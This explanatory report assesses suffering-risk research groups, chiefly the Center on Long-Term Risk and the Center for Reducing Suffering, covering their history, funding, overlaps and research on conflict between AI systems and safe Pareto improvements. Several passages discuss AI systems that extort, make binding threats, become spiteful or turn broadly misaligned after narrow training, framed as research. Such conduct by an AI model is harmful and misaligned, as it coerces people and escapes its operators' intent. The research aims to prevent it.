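# Research organizations that work to reduce suffering risks: how to assess their agendas, money, people and influence

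## What suffering-risk organizations are and how they came about

Suffering-risk organizations are small non-profit groups that study how to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The two main ones are the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), a think tank with about three staff. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. Staff at both groups write papers and essays and train newcomers, and CLR also makes grants and runs experiments on language models. Neither group runs a relief programme, so assessing them means assessing research, much of it about events that may never happen.

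### The ideas behind the groups

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on an astronomical or cosmically significant scale. Human extinction is not in itself an s-risk, and an s-risk could materialize even if humanity survives and prospers.

Digital minds are a common example. Future software might be able to feel pain, and companies might run it in enormous numbers because copies cost almost nothing, with no law to protect it. Factory farming is the nearest present-day parallel. Tobias Baumann, a co-founder of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), notes in a post on its *How can we best reduce suffering?* page that tens of billions of animals live and die miserably in factory farms. A civilization that spread through space could repeat this kind of treatment on many planets, even if nobody involved was cruel.

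People who work on s-risks usually hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give primary or special weight to preventing suffering. The most extreme is negative utilitarianism, on which only reducing suffering matters. Most of the others allow that other things matter too, and the staff of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) place themselves among these. They write in *About us* that suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", a belief they hold within what they call a commonsensical value pluralism. The word "easily" allows that enough happiness could in principle make up for terrible suffering, so a donor who thinks this can still share CLR's priorities.

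The case for working on s-risks combines suffering-focused ethics with longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) sets out the reasoning in *About us*. It holds that suffering matters equally whenever it happens and whoever experiences it, including wild animals, invertebrates and perhaps artificial beings. Because the long-term future contains, in expectation, the vast majority of sentient beings, CRS concludes that a person who wants to reduce as much suffering as possible should focus mainly on the future. It argues that the worst future outcomes deserve priority because they are so large, so severe and likely enough to matter, and adds that few people work on them.

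The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in expectation", which means weighting each possible future by its probability. A modest chance of a vast population then counts for more than the certainty of a small one. A reader who thinks nobody can predict or steer the far future may accept every moral premise in the argument and still give to a charity that helps people now, such as a hospice.

### Which groups count

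As a workable test, a group counts as a suffering-risk research organization if it states that reducing suffering is one of its aims, does research as a main activity, and attends to the long-term future.

Without the condition that an organization state the aim of reducing s-risks, a large part of AI safety would qualify, since work that keeps powerful AI systems under control may also avert s-risks. The research condition excludes many grantmakers and campaigners, and the condition about the long-term future excludes the thousands of charities that relieve suffering now.

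The test relies on what groups write about themselves, so the result can depend on which text one reads. The *Transparency* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) summarizes its charitable purposes as education about emerging technologies and any other charitable purposes that the trustees determine, in particular grantmaking. This summary does not mention suffering. However, CLR's staff name the reduction of involuntary suffering as their primary ethical focus under the heading of values, and the summary of a 2026 research agenda by Niels Warncke in CLR's *Research* list describes the organization's overall mission as reducing the risk of astronomical suffering from powerful AI. These statements are clear enough for CLR to pass, but a donor should know that the legal purposes, as worded, would let the trustees turn to other questions about technology without amending those purposes.

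CRS qualifies by its own description. Its stated mission is to reduce severe suffering, with particular attention to worst-case outcomes from advanced AI or expansion into space, and it exists to do and promote research.

The Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS), in Geneva, is as clearly focused on suffering as either of them but falls short on the other two conditions. It calls itself a "think-and-do tank" and wants society to make preventing intense suffering its highest ethical priority. It has published on that theme, but most of the work it reports is advocacy. Its staff have campaigned for access to morphine for terminal cancer patients in poorer countries, and a collaboration in Burkina Faso led to the launch of a process to set up a national palliative care programme. They also press for legal access to psychedelics for people with cluster headaches. OPIS states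 no aim about the far future when it describes itself. It is a useful check on the argument above because it shows that people can put intense suffering before everything else and conclude that they should work on behalf of patients alive today.

The Sentience Institute, in New York, counts as a suffering-risk organization only on a generous reading of the term. According to its *Expanding humanity's moral circle*, the institute studies long-term social and technological change, particularly digital minds and moral circle expansion, which means widening the set of beings whose interests people take into account. The Sentience Institute (2022) described its research as longtermist. It therefore does research with a long-term outlook, but its aim of reducing suffering is less direct. The institute has presented a wider moral circle as a means of preventing suffering, now and in the far future,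 but the goal it sets itself is the wider circle.

Two other organizations work close to the field and often appear in its documents. One is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research to improve the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, meaning the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organizations. It looks for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. Like CLR, it worries that an AI system that can bind itself to a fair agreement can also bind itself to a coercive threat. Its stated mission is "the benefit of all", which does not mention suffering. Neither do its charitable objects in the Charity Commission's *Governing document COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, which concern research on AI and the safety of the public. The foundation may well reduce s-risks, but it does not claim to exist for that purpose, so it would be unfair to mark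 it down for failing to do so.

Macroscopic Ventures, in Basel, mainly gives grants and makes investments, though it also researches what its own priorities should be. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* profile gives its mission as helping to build "a future guided by reason and compassion". Its fields include AI, malevolent actors and animal welfare. The *Macroscopic Ventures* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists both CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation among the organization's past grantees. Older documents may use its previous names. An earlier EA Forum entry records that it started in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research and became Polaris Ventures in July 2022.

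Applied strictly, the test therefore leaves only CLR and CRS. Baumann named the same two when an interviewer asked him who focuses mainly on s-risks, though he is not a neutral source.

| Organization | Founded | Base | Legal form | Stated aim | Status in late 2026 | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | 2013 | London | Charitable incorporated organisation (England and Wales) | Address worst-case risks from advanced AI; primary ethical focus on involuntary suffering | Active | Counts |
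| Center for Reducing Suffering | 2020 | No head office stated; UK bank account | Non-profit; no charity number on its transparency page | Reduce severe suffering, with attention to worst cases from AI or space expansion | Active; raising money to hire researchers | Counts |
| Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering | 2016 | Geneva | Swiss non-profit association | Prevent the intense suffering of all sentient beings | Active | Mainly advocacy; no stated long-term aim |
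| Sentience Institute | 2017 | New York | US tax-exempt nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Study long-term change, digital minds and moral circle expansion | Active by its own description | Borderline; suffering aim indirect |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | 2021 | Registered in England and Wales | Charitable company | Improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all | Active | No stated suffering aim |
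| Macroscopic Ventures | 2019 | Basel | Swiss nonprofit | Help build a future guided by reason and compassion | Active; team of 14 | Grantmaker; no stated suffering aim |

An organization's legal form affects what donors can verify and what tax relief is available, though it doesn't indicate the quality of the research. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, oversees CLR. Its *Governance CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry shows that the tax authority recognizes CLR for Gift Aid, the scheme that lets a British charity reclaim basic-rate tax on donations. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Transparency* page describes CRS as an independent non-profit and links to its annual financial reports for 2021 to 2024. CRS says only that large donations may be tax-deductible through an intermediary. A British donor can therefore look CLR up on an official register but has to rely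 mainly on CRS itself for information about CRS's finances.

### From volunteer project to British charity

CLR started in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). Volunteers did all the work in the first six months, so it had no expenses. In 2014 it spent 28,422 US dollars.

Brian Tomasik, who helped to found FRI, had already written about many of the questions it would study. He studied computer science, mathematics and statistics, worked as a data scientist at Microsoft, and has published more than 100 pieces on his website, *Essays on Reducing Suffering*. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which he now advises, describes their subjects as ethics, animal welfare and far-future scenarios. Tomasik's contribution was to combine these subjects. He took animal advocates' habit of counting every creature that can suffer, including wild animals, and applied it to speculation about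 what an advanced civilization might do. In an essay on the risks of astronomical future suffering, he asked whether the spread of human civilization into space would multiply suffering. FRI took up that question, and its staff later introduced the short form "s-risk". CLR's list of research outputs includes work from 2009, four years before the organization was founded.

FRI belonged to a Swiss parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a family of non-profits that set out to do the most good "in terms of reducing suffering". EAF came out of two groups, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, which carried out its activities in 2015. EA Forum's *Effective Altruism Foundation* entry lists a fundraising project, Raising for Effective Giving, among its other ventures. Another was Sentience Politics, where the two founders of the Sentience Institute worked before they started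 the institute in 2017. According to an old description on LessWrong, a discussion forum, FRI's work in these years drew on international relations, sociology and philosophy as well as AI, and its concern extended to animals and possible digital minds.

Because CLR was a project and not a legal body, its finances from 2018 are included under "EAF core" in its parent's accounts. The figures up to 2021 are mostly in Swiss francs. Anyone who wants to know what the research cost in those years has to start from the parent's accounts.

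EAF began as a way to coordinate effective altruists in German-speaking countries, but it handed that work to others in 2018. Its staff moved to London in late 2019, partly to find and keep researchers and partly to be near colleagues there and in Oxford. They hired a new research director, Jesse Clifton, and published a research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving AI. On 6 March 2020 they dropped both old brands and became the Center on Long-Term Risk.

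The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained why it had dropped its earlier names. The staff found "Foundational Research Institute" "confusing and grandiose" for a group of their size, and outsiders had told them so. British law protects the word "institute", which also suggested a body that mainly publishes in academic journals, whereas they also made grants, ran workshops and gave career advice. The EAF name no longer described their work, and people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate organization in Britain. With help from people in the movement, the staff collected more than 600 ideas for a new name and narrowed them down in stages.

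They also decided to keep the word "suffering" out of the name. In their experience, academics and other people outside effective altruism associated the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes. They thought "risk" conveyed the purpose well enough, and they planned to state the focus on suffering in the tagline and mission statement. The group published these reasons on the day it changed its name, so it was not hiding much, though a critic might still call the choice concealment. The later shift away from that plan deserves more attention. By 2026 the statement under "Our mission" referred to worst-case risks from advanced AI and harm on an unprecedented scale, and the word "suffering" had moved down the page to the paragraph on values. Someone who first encounters CLR through its AI research could easily miss that the research is meant to reduce suffering.

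The change also affected the research team's parent, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). Its own announcement, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020), said that CLR would carry out most of EAF's activities from then on. This put the s-risk work of both bodies under one name, with a team of about ten full-time equivalents by the end of the year. The legal entities kept the EAF name because changing that too would have taken more effort.

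CRS also dates from 2020. The EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering* entry names Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding as its founders. Baumann had been a quantitative trader and had researched cooperative AI at University College London. Vinding, a mathematician by training, had written several books on ethics and published another, *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, that year. In a fundraising post in November 2020, Baumann wrote that they had "officially set up" CRS that year. CRS's About page does not explain why they wanted a second group, but their appeals to donors stress an open-ended programme on how best to reduce suffering, which they say fills an important gap. It is reasonable to infer from the timing that they meant the breadth CLR was giving up, since CLR had just committed itself to an agenda on AI and conflict.

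Any quarrel between CLR and CRS did not last. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK* entry, Baumann became a CLR trustee on 1 December 2021, more than a year after he co-founded CRS. Similarly, Clifton now works as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures and sits on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which Macroscopic funds. Such overlaps are probably unavoidable in a field this small, and they make cooperation easy. But outsiders should give less weight to praise or funding between these organizations than to the same support from an unconnected one.

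CLR's legal separation from its parent took most of 2021. The trustees adopted the current text of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Constitution* (2021) on 25 March, and the Charity Commission registered the new body on 7 July as a charitable incorporated organisation, a form that lets a charity sign contracts and employ people in its own name. CLR's operations passed to the British charity at the end of the year. The register gives Effective Altruism Foundation as a previous name, which is consistent with the 2020 decision to leave the legal entities unchanged. The constitution follows the "foundation" model, under which the trustees are the only voting members. Because no wider membership can vote the board out, the choice of trustees matters more than it would in an association.

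The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) kept supporting the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) after the split, for instance by collecting donations on its behalf, according to an older version of CLR's *Transparency* page. EAF has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, and CLR dates the end of its operations to 2025. EAF's website now recommends CLR to former supporters as a group with a similar mission. CLR still refers readers to that website for detailed financial reports from most years before 2022, so part of the public record of the oldest s-risk organization depends on the website of a foundation in liquidation.

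## How the Center on Long-Term Risk came to focus on conflict between AI systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) dates nearly everything it publishes, so outsiders can check its account of its history against its work. CLR's review of 2022 divided that history into three phases. CLR began in 2011 as a student group in Switzerland, grew from 2016, and "matured" from 2019, when its staff dropped their other projects and did only research. CLR calls this account simplified. It mostly holds up, but it doesn't cover a second change of direction, which came after 2022.

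### Ethics, priorities and a growing interest in AI

From 2013 to 2018 the Center on Long-Term Risk, then called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), published on almost any question that might matter for reducing suffering. Much of the work was moral philosophy. Its research page still lists essays on whether a satisfied desire adds anything good to the world or merely avoids a frustrated one, and on whether simple learning programs deserve moral consideration. In 2015 the staff scored open questions in ethics by priority. They gave 7 out of 10 to the claim that adding bad lives makes the world worse while adding good lives does not make it better. They gave 5 to the question of what counts as suffering and whether any occurs in fundamental physics.

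Other essays compared causes, such as moral advocacy and direct work on new technologies. A smaller number covered decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and especially puzzles in which an agent faces a copy or a predictor of itself.

The group wrote about AI from its first year. One 2013 essay warned that governments might be the first to build general AI and that hostility between them could make them careless. Another argued that agents with different values often gain more from compromise than from fighting. In 2014 the group still treated it as an open question whether AI under human control would cause more suffering than AI that had escaped it. These essays had not yet been developed into a research programme.

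The case for putting AI first took shape in 2016. It began with the problem that most attempts to steer the distant future probably have no lasting effect, because rulers die and institutions change. FRI's researchers expected AI systems smarter than people to be better than people at preserving themselves and their goals, so the goals such a system had when it gained power might still shape events long afterwards. By 2022 the Center on Long-Term Risk described the futures it wanted to prevent as ones that lock a significant fraction of sentient beings into intense misery. It thought such a lock-in would most likely involve transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

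In a second essay from 2016, FRI compared the ways AI could go wrong, some of which might involve enormously more suffering than others. It argued that most people in AI safety were aiming for a narrow best case, so hardly anyone was trying to rule out the worst failures.

The group considered malice, accidents and conflict as sources of the worst failures, and came to concentrate on conflict. An AI system with no interest in people has no obvious motive to make them suffer. It might kill them for their resources, which would be a catastrophe but not in itself an s-risk. Conflict can create a motive, because an agent that wants a concession will threaten whatever its opponent most wants to avoid. If the opponent cares about suffering, the effective threat is to create suffering. Most threateners would rather not carry out the threat, but some will do so to stay credible, and a powerful system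 could do it on a vast scale. By 2018, a post on FRI's list had identified extortion and escalating conflict as an important form of s-risk.

The weakest part of this reasoning is the assumption that great suffering happens only when someone has a motive to cause it. Factory farming causes suffering as a by-product of producing cheap meat, without anyone making threats. FRI itself had published a dialogue in 2013 on whether a superintelligent system's internal processes might suffer as a by-product of its computing. Donors who think astronomical suffering is more likely to come from neglect than from extortion have less reason to fund work on AI conflict and more reason to fund work on the moral status of digital minds.

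### The 2020 agenda

Jesse Clifton turned the argument into a research programme in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He proposed to study "cooperation failures", meaning destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas that destroy value over long periods. Scholars have studied such failures among people for generations, but Clifton gave three reasons why AI might change them: AI systems may become better at making credible commitments, at modifying themselves or building successors, and at modelling one another. The losses from a failed bargain also grow with the power of the parties. People with narrow but powerful AI tools could fail in the same ways, so he did not assume that the parties would be independent AI agents.

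Anyone who uses this document as evidence should check which copy they have. The copy on CLR's website is dated January 2020 but uses the name "CLR", which the group adopted only that March, so someone has edited it since. The Effective Altruism Foundation, CLR's parent at the time, posted a version on LessWrong under its own name.

After the introduction, the agenda has six parts, the first of which covers strategy and governance. Clifton asks how many powerful actors there will be when transformative AI arrives. He doubts that concentrated power is clearly safer, even though a single dominant actor would have nobody left to fight, because scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which distributions of power are safest. He also asks which policies could concentrate or spread AI capabilities without setting off an arms race. His suggested case studies include nuclear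 deterrence, ransomware and the economics of hostage-taking.

The second part deals with credibility, meaning whether others have reason to believe an agent's promises and threats. The third concerns peaceful bargaining strategies, which rational agents would prefer to any that lead to destructive conflict. One candidate is the surrogate goal, a harmless goal that an agent adopts so that others threaten it instead of what the agent really cares about. CLR's later work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to bargaining that leave every party at least as well off, grew out of this idea.

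The fourth part of Clifton's agenda covers existing machine learning. Researchers can already train several AI agents together and observe whether they learn to cooperate, or give the agents access to one another's workings. The fifth part covers AI systems that a person operates or oversees. People bargain differently from the ideal players of game theory, so Clifton calls for experiments on how they behave towards machines. In the last part, on the foundations of rational agency, he asks how agents with limited computing power should reason, and whether they should take account of non-causal links between their decisions and those of other agents.

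This was a lot for a group of about ten people. Clifton addressed it partly to outside researchers, marking each part with the disciplines it drew on, from public policy to formal epistemology. CLR's own researchers worked on some parts more than others. Their list contains several papers each on commitment, bargaining and decision theory, but nothing that is plainly an experiment on bargaining between people and AI systems.

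### Why rational agents might still fight

Fighting wastes resources, so two rational agents should be able to find a deal that both prefer. Clifton starts from three explanations for why they might fail to, which the political scientist James Fearon defended in 1995: the parties have private information, cannot commit to a settlement, or cannot divide what they are fighting over.

He sets the third aside with an example from another political scientist, Robert Powell. Two countries claim a territory worth *d*. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost each side *c*. Fighting is worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. Suppose both trust a simulator that gives the first country the same chance of winning. Letting one run of the simulator decide who gets the territory is worth *pd* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* to the second.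 Each avoids the cost of war without dividing the territory.

The other two problems are easier to see with invented numbers. Say the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. War is then worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while the simulator gives them 60 and 40.

**Private information.** Now suppose each country has secret weapons. The first puts its own chance of winning at 90 per cent, and the second puts its own at 60. The first will accept no less than 70 and the second no less than 40, so no division of 100 satisfies both. More generally, a deal becomes impossible once the two estimates total more than 1 + 2*c*/*d*. The countries could reveal their secrets, but each gains by exaggerating its strength, so neither can take the other's word. AI systems that can inspect one another may be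 able to avoid this problem. Anthony DiGiovanni and Clifton followed up on this idea in a 2022 paper on agents that reveal information only on certain conditions.

The countries may also fight because they cannot make credible commitments. Even if they agree on the odds, the loser of the simulation may refuse to hand over the territory. Similarly, a country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack while it still has the advantage, because the rival may break a promise of peace once the balance of power changes.

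In what game theorists call a program equilibrium, players submit computer programs instead of choosing moves, and each program can read the others before it acts. A program can therefore cooperate on condition that its opponent will too. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), by Caspar Oesterheld, proposed a simpler and sturdier program of this kind. The earlier ones were either fragile or hard to compute, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the paper. But the same methods would also make threats credible, so progress on them could do harm as well as good.

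The game of Chicken shows how commitment races go wrong. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In Clifton's version, both score 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash once in a hundred games on average. Neither driver can do better by changing this policy alone, although both would do better if both always swerved.

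In a game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Both drivers therefore want to do this first, and if they do it at the same time, they crash. Daniel Kokotajlo, later a CLR researcher, described the general problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), focusing on agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent ignores how its options arose, even if somebody bullied it into them, so it gives in to any threat that can no longer be withdrawn. Others can foresee this, so they have a reason to commit early, before they have thought the matter through.

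Transparency can slow a race to make binding commitments, because a country that watches its rival closely can notice a doomsday device under construction and hold back from building its own. But it can also speed up the race, because throwing out a steering wheel is pointless if the other driver can't see it. Clifton left the question of when each happens to future research.

Even if the two countries have no secrets and can enforce any deal, they may fight because they disagree about what is fair. The first country gains from any share between 40 and 80. Its leaders may think a fair division follows the odds of winning and demand 60, while the other side may think an equal split is fair and demand 50. Either rule would prevent war, but the two demands add up to 110 when only 100 is available. If neither side gives way, they will fight over which rule to use.

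The same difficulty affects AI systems trained to cooperate. In 2020 Clifton and Maxime Riché built learning agents that pursue a shared measure of welfare and punish a partner who departs from the plan. In two test games the agents cooperated with copies of themselves and avoided exploitation by others. But copies share a measure of welfare. The agents might mistake one trained on a different measure for a cheat and punish it for following its own standard of fairness. Julian Stastny, Riché, Clifton and three co-authors examined this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021).

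All these models describe idealized players. Clifton says that real AI systems may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no utility function captures. The models therefore show that intelligence alone does not guarantee peace, but not how often advanced AI systems would fight.

### Would capable or aligned systems avoid conflict anyway?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need for specialists in AI conflict. Very capable systems should recognise that conflict is wasteful and find a way to avoid it. Systems that do what people want should avoid it too, since people rarely want a catastrophic war. If so, a donor might as well support ordinary AI safety work.

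Clifton, Samuel Martin and DiGiovanni addressed this objection in a 2022 series of posts, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) The Center on Long-Term Risk's summaries give two pairs of claims, and at least one claim in each pair has to be true for such work to change the outcome.

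The first pair concerns whether conflict would happen at all:

- *Capabilities aren't sufficient.* AI systems might fail to avoid conflict that is costly even by their own standards.
- *Conflict isn't costly.* What people regard as a disaster might cost the AI systems little, or even please them.

The first claim rests on the mechanisms described above. A cleverer agent still gains by bluffing, and in a commitment race the agent that stops to think may lose to one that doesn't. But greater capability also brings better tools for avoiding conflict, such as trusted simulators and code that others can check, so much depends on whether AI systems get these tools before they can make irrevocable threats. The second claim concerns spiteful systems, which value their opponents' losses for their own sake and so have less reason to settle, however clever they are.

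The second pair concerns intent alignment, which means that a system tries to do what its operators want:

- *Intent alignment isn't sufficient.* Aligned systems could still end up in conflicts that their operators would not endorse.
- *Intent alignment isn't necessary.* Developers might reduce the risk of conflict even in systems that they have failed to align.

Alignment may not be enough to prevent conflict, because an obedient system might make a binding threat on its operator's behalf before either understood the consequences. But it could also warn its operator or spend a month studying bargaining theory first. The better its advice, the less need people have to work out the theory in advance.

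The claim that alignment isn't necessary distinguishes CLR more, because it implies that some work would help in the cases where mainstream safety research has failed. It is also harder to believe, since developers who couldn't give a system the goals they wanted would still have to give it one particular trait, or prevent it from having one. Nicolas Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton explored how to do this in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), and CLR's later experiments on malicious traits in language models also rest on the hope that it is possible.

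In its review of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk wrote that the series "didn't get much engagement", though outside researchers had responded well to drafts. The staff also reported that they had not yet shared a significant majority of the year's conflict research with its intended audience. They had begun to move from studying the causes of conflict to working on remedies, including surrogate goals, ways to prevent conflict-seeking preferences, and a manual for people who oversee the training of AI systems. They were also preparing a first set of tests of how language models reason about cooperation.

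### Counting the outputs

Organizations can easily revise their statements of purpose, so it is useful to compare those statements with what the staff published. One version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research page listed 139 outputs, 14 of them from 2026. Of those 14, nine were labeled as work on model personas, the bundles of traits that language models show, and five were labeled as work on SPIs. The staff later added a plan for their 2027 SPI work, bringing the total to 140.

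The table sorts the 140 items by CLR's own labels. An item labelled both "multi-agent systems" and "safe Pareto improvements" (SPIs) counts under "multi-agent systems". The 2020 agenda is labelled both SPIs and prioritization, and counts under SPIs.

| CLR's label | 2009–12 | 2013–18 | 2019–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and meta-ethics | 1 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
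| Prioritization and macrostrategy | 1 | 21 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 32 |
| Decision theory | 0 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| AI forecasting | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Multi-agent systems | 0 | 4 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 23 |
| Safe Pareto improvements only, plus the 2020 agenda | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |
| Model personas | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Other | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| No label | 0 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 2 | 64 | 39 | 12 | 23 | 140 |

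The Center's research did change focus in 2019. Ethics and prioritization made up 69 per cent of its outputs from 2013 to 2018 and 21 per cent from 2019 to 2022. Between the same periods, work on conflict (the multi-agent and SPI rows combined) rose from 6 to 38 per cent. It then fell to 33 per cent, and to 30 per cent in 2025–26, when 61 per cent of outputs were about personas.

The labels are somewhat misleading. CLR's staff assigned at least some of them in retrospect. Two posts from 2018 carry the SPI label, although Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published their paper on SPIs only in 2021. A measurement agenda from 2024 is listed under personas, although its stated concern was deliberately inflicted suffering during conflict between AI systems. But at least five essays from 2013 and 2014 also deal with compromise, cooperation or arms races and are listed under prioritization or forecasting.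 Counting all five as conflict work would raise its early share from 6 to 14 per cent, so the change in 2019 was large but smaller than the table suggests.

The items without labels matter most in 2019–22. One of the six belongs to the series on AI conflict, and three discuss when or how fast advanced AI will arrive. With those three added, forecasting accounts for ten of the 39 outputs, or about a quarter, from years when CLR presented itself mainly as a group working on conflict.

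A count also gives a blog post the same weight as a journal article, and it credits CLR with work that others led. Seth Baum's 2019 paper on the long-term paths of civilization has 14 authors. Jan Betley is the first author of the best-known persona paper, on emergent misalignment (bad behaviour across many contexts after training on one narrow kind of data). The list includes that research twice, once for a conference and once for *Nature*. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) fairly describes CLR's part in the original paper as a collaboration.

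In 2022 the center's staffing was weighted much more heavily toward conflict than its published work alone would suggest. Seven researchers belonged to the conflict group, while the other research group had two left after a departure. The 2025 review also mentions unpublished experiments on spite and internal research on when it is safe to intervene at all.

With these corrections, the count supports CLR's account of 2019 and adds a second shift, towards the traits of individual models. CLR was slow to update its descriptions of itself. In the 2025 review, its staff still wrote that their research was primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation, although five of its eight outputs that year were about personas. By August 2026, CLR named harmful propensities in AI systems first and cooperation failures second. The two subjects overlap, since a spiteful system would make a dangerous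 bargaining partner, but a donor mainly interested in AI conflict should ask how much of a gift would go to that work.

### The work that shrank

CLR published a page of priority areas in August 2020. It now calls the page outdated but says several of the areas remain relevant. Three lines of work have since become less prominent.

Kokotajlo wrote much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's forecasting work. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) he asked what people could build with the algorithms of 2020 and a trillion times more computing power, and how likely it was that the result would transform the world. He wanted to turn a vague dispute over timing into a question with a definite answer. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021) he wrote a history of the coming year, then of each following year, taking the earlier ones as given. He left for OpenAI early in 2022 because, as he told the Center,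 forecasting benefits from being inside a laboratory. The last item with the forecasting label dates from 2021, so this work seems to have depended heavily on him.

In their influential essay *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann observed that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. CLR has not built a programme on human malevolence, but its persona researchers now study spite and sadism in language models.

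Acausal cooperation means cooperation between agents that cannot affect each other, based on the similarity of their decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of yourself, each of you does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but you both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Your copy reasons as you do, so your decision to cooperate is evidence that it will cooperate too. Oesterheld extended this to a universe large enough to contain many similar decision-makers with different values. If the reasoning holds, an altruist should act on a compromise between all their values, expecting them to do the same. CLR calls this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

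The first dispute is over decision theory, because causal decision theory, on which only the effects of an action count, mostly gives no support to ECL. Someone who rejects that theory still has to work out what the compromise would be. A 2023 paper on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list treats ECL as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows the others' values. To reach an efficient outcome, all the cooperators would have to maximize the same weighted sum of their goals. In several toy examples, the gains from cooperation shrink as an agent becomes less confident that the others exist. A 2024 post raises the more practical doubt that a person's decisions may resemble those of people with the same values much more closely than anyone else's, in which case ECL would give humans and early AI systems little guidance.

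In 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) argued that if evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is right, it becomes much more important that AI systems, even aligned ones, cooperate well with agents whose values differ from their own. That year Tristan Cook, now CLR's managing director, modelled the chance that a civilization from Earth would meet aliens, partly because that chance affects how much conflict to expect.

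Little of this research now reaches the public list, where only one item since the start of 2025 has the decision theory label. But the work has continued. In 2025 CLR's staff wrote up earlier internal advice on how to keep AI systems from making high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, and CLR planned to hire a community coordinator for 2026, partly to coordinate researchers in this area.

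## The work on safe Pareto improvements

The word "safe" in "safe Pareto improvement" (SPI) means that nobody ends up worse off, however the parties would otherwise have bargained. They can therefore accept an SPI without agreeing on a fair division or predicting who would back down. The two countries in the earlier example would still disagree about what is fair, but the disagreement would do them less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has made SPIs its main theoretical project. The idea is easiest to understand and criticize in its oldest form, the surrogate goal.

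### Surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk traces surrogate goals to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did there in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, independently considered a similar idea.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a business dispute. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes her money and Bob's business suffers.

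Bob can prepare by giving his agent the additional goal of stopping Alice from burning 100 dollars, and making it care about this exactly as much as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and is just as likely to work, but carrying it out would not harm Bob. In the cases that worry CLR, the original threat might be to create suffering on a vast scale, and the surrogate would be something that hurts nobody.

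A surrogate goal avoids the problems with two other options. Bob could commit his agent never to give in to threats, but that would leave Alice worse off, so she would have a reason to resist it. He could pay her to leave him alone, but then he would have to estimate how strong her bargaining position is.

The new goal has to be credible, because Alice will switch threats only if she trusts that the agent has it. She also needs a reason to switch, since she is indifferent between the threats if the agent cares equally about both. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni suggests making the agent as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an ordinary one that would take Alice slightly more resources to carry out. She can then use slightly fewer resources by choosing the surrogate threat, which is harmless.

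### The formal definition

Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In their model, each player sends a representative to play a game. The players can't assign probabilities to how the representatives will play, but they can change the representatives' instructions beforehand.

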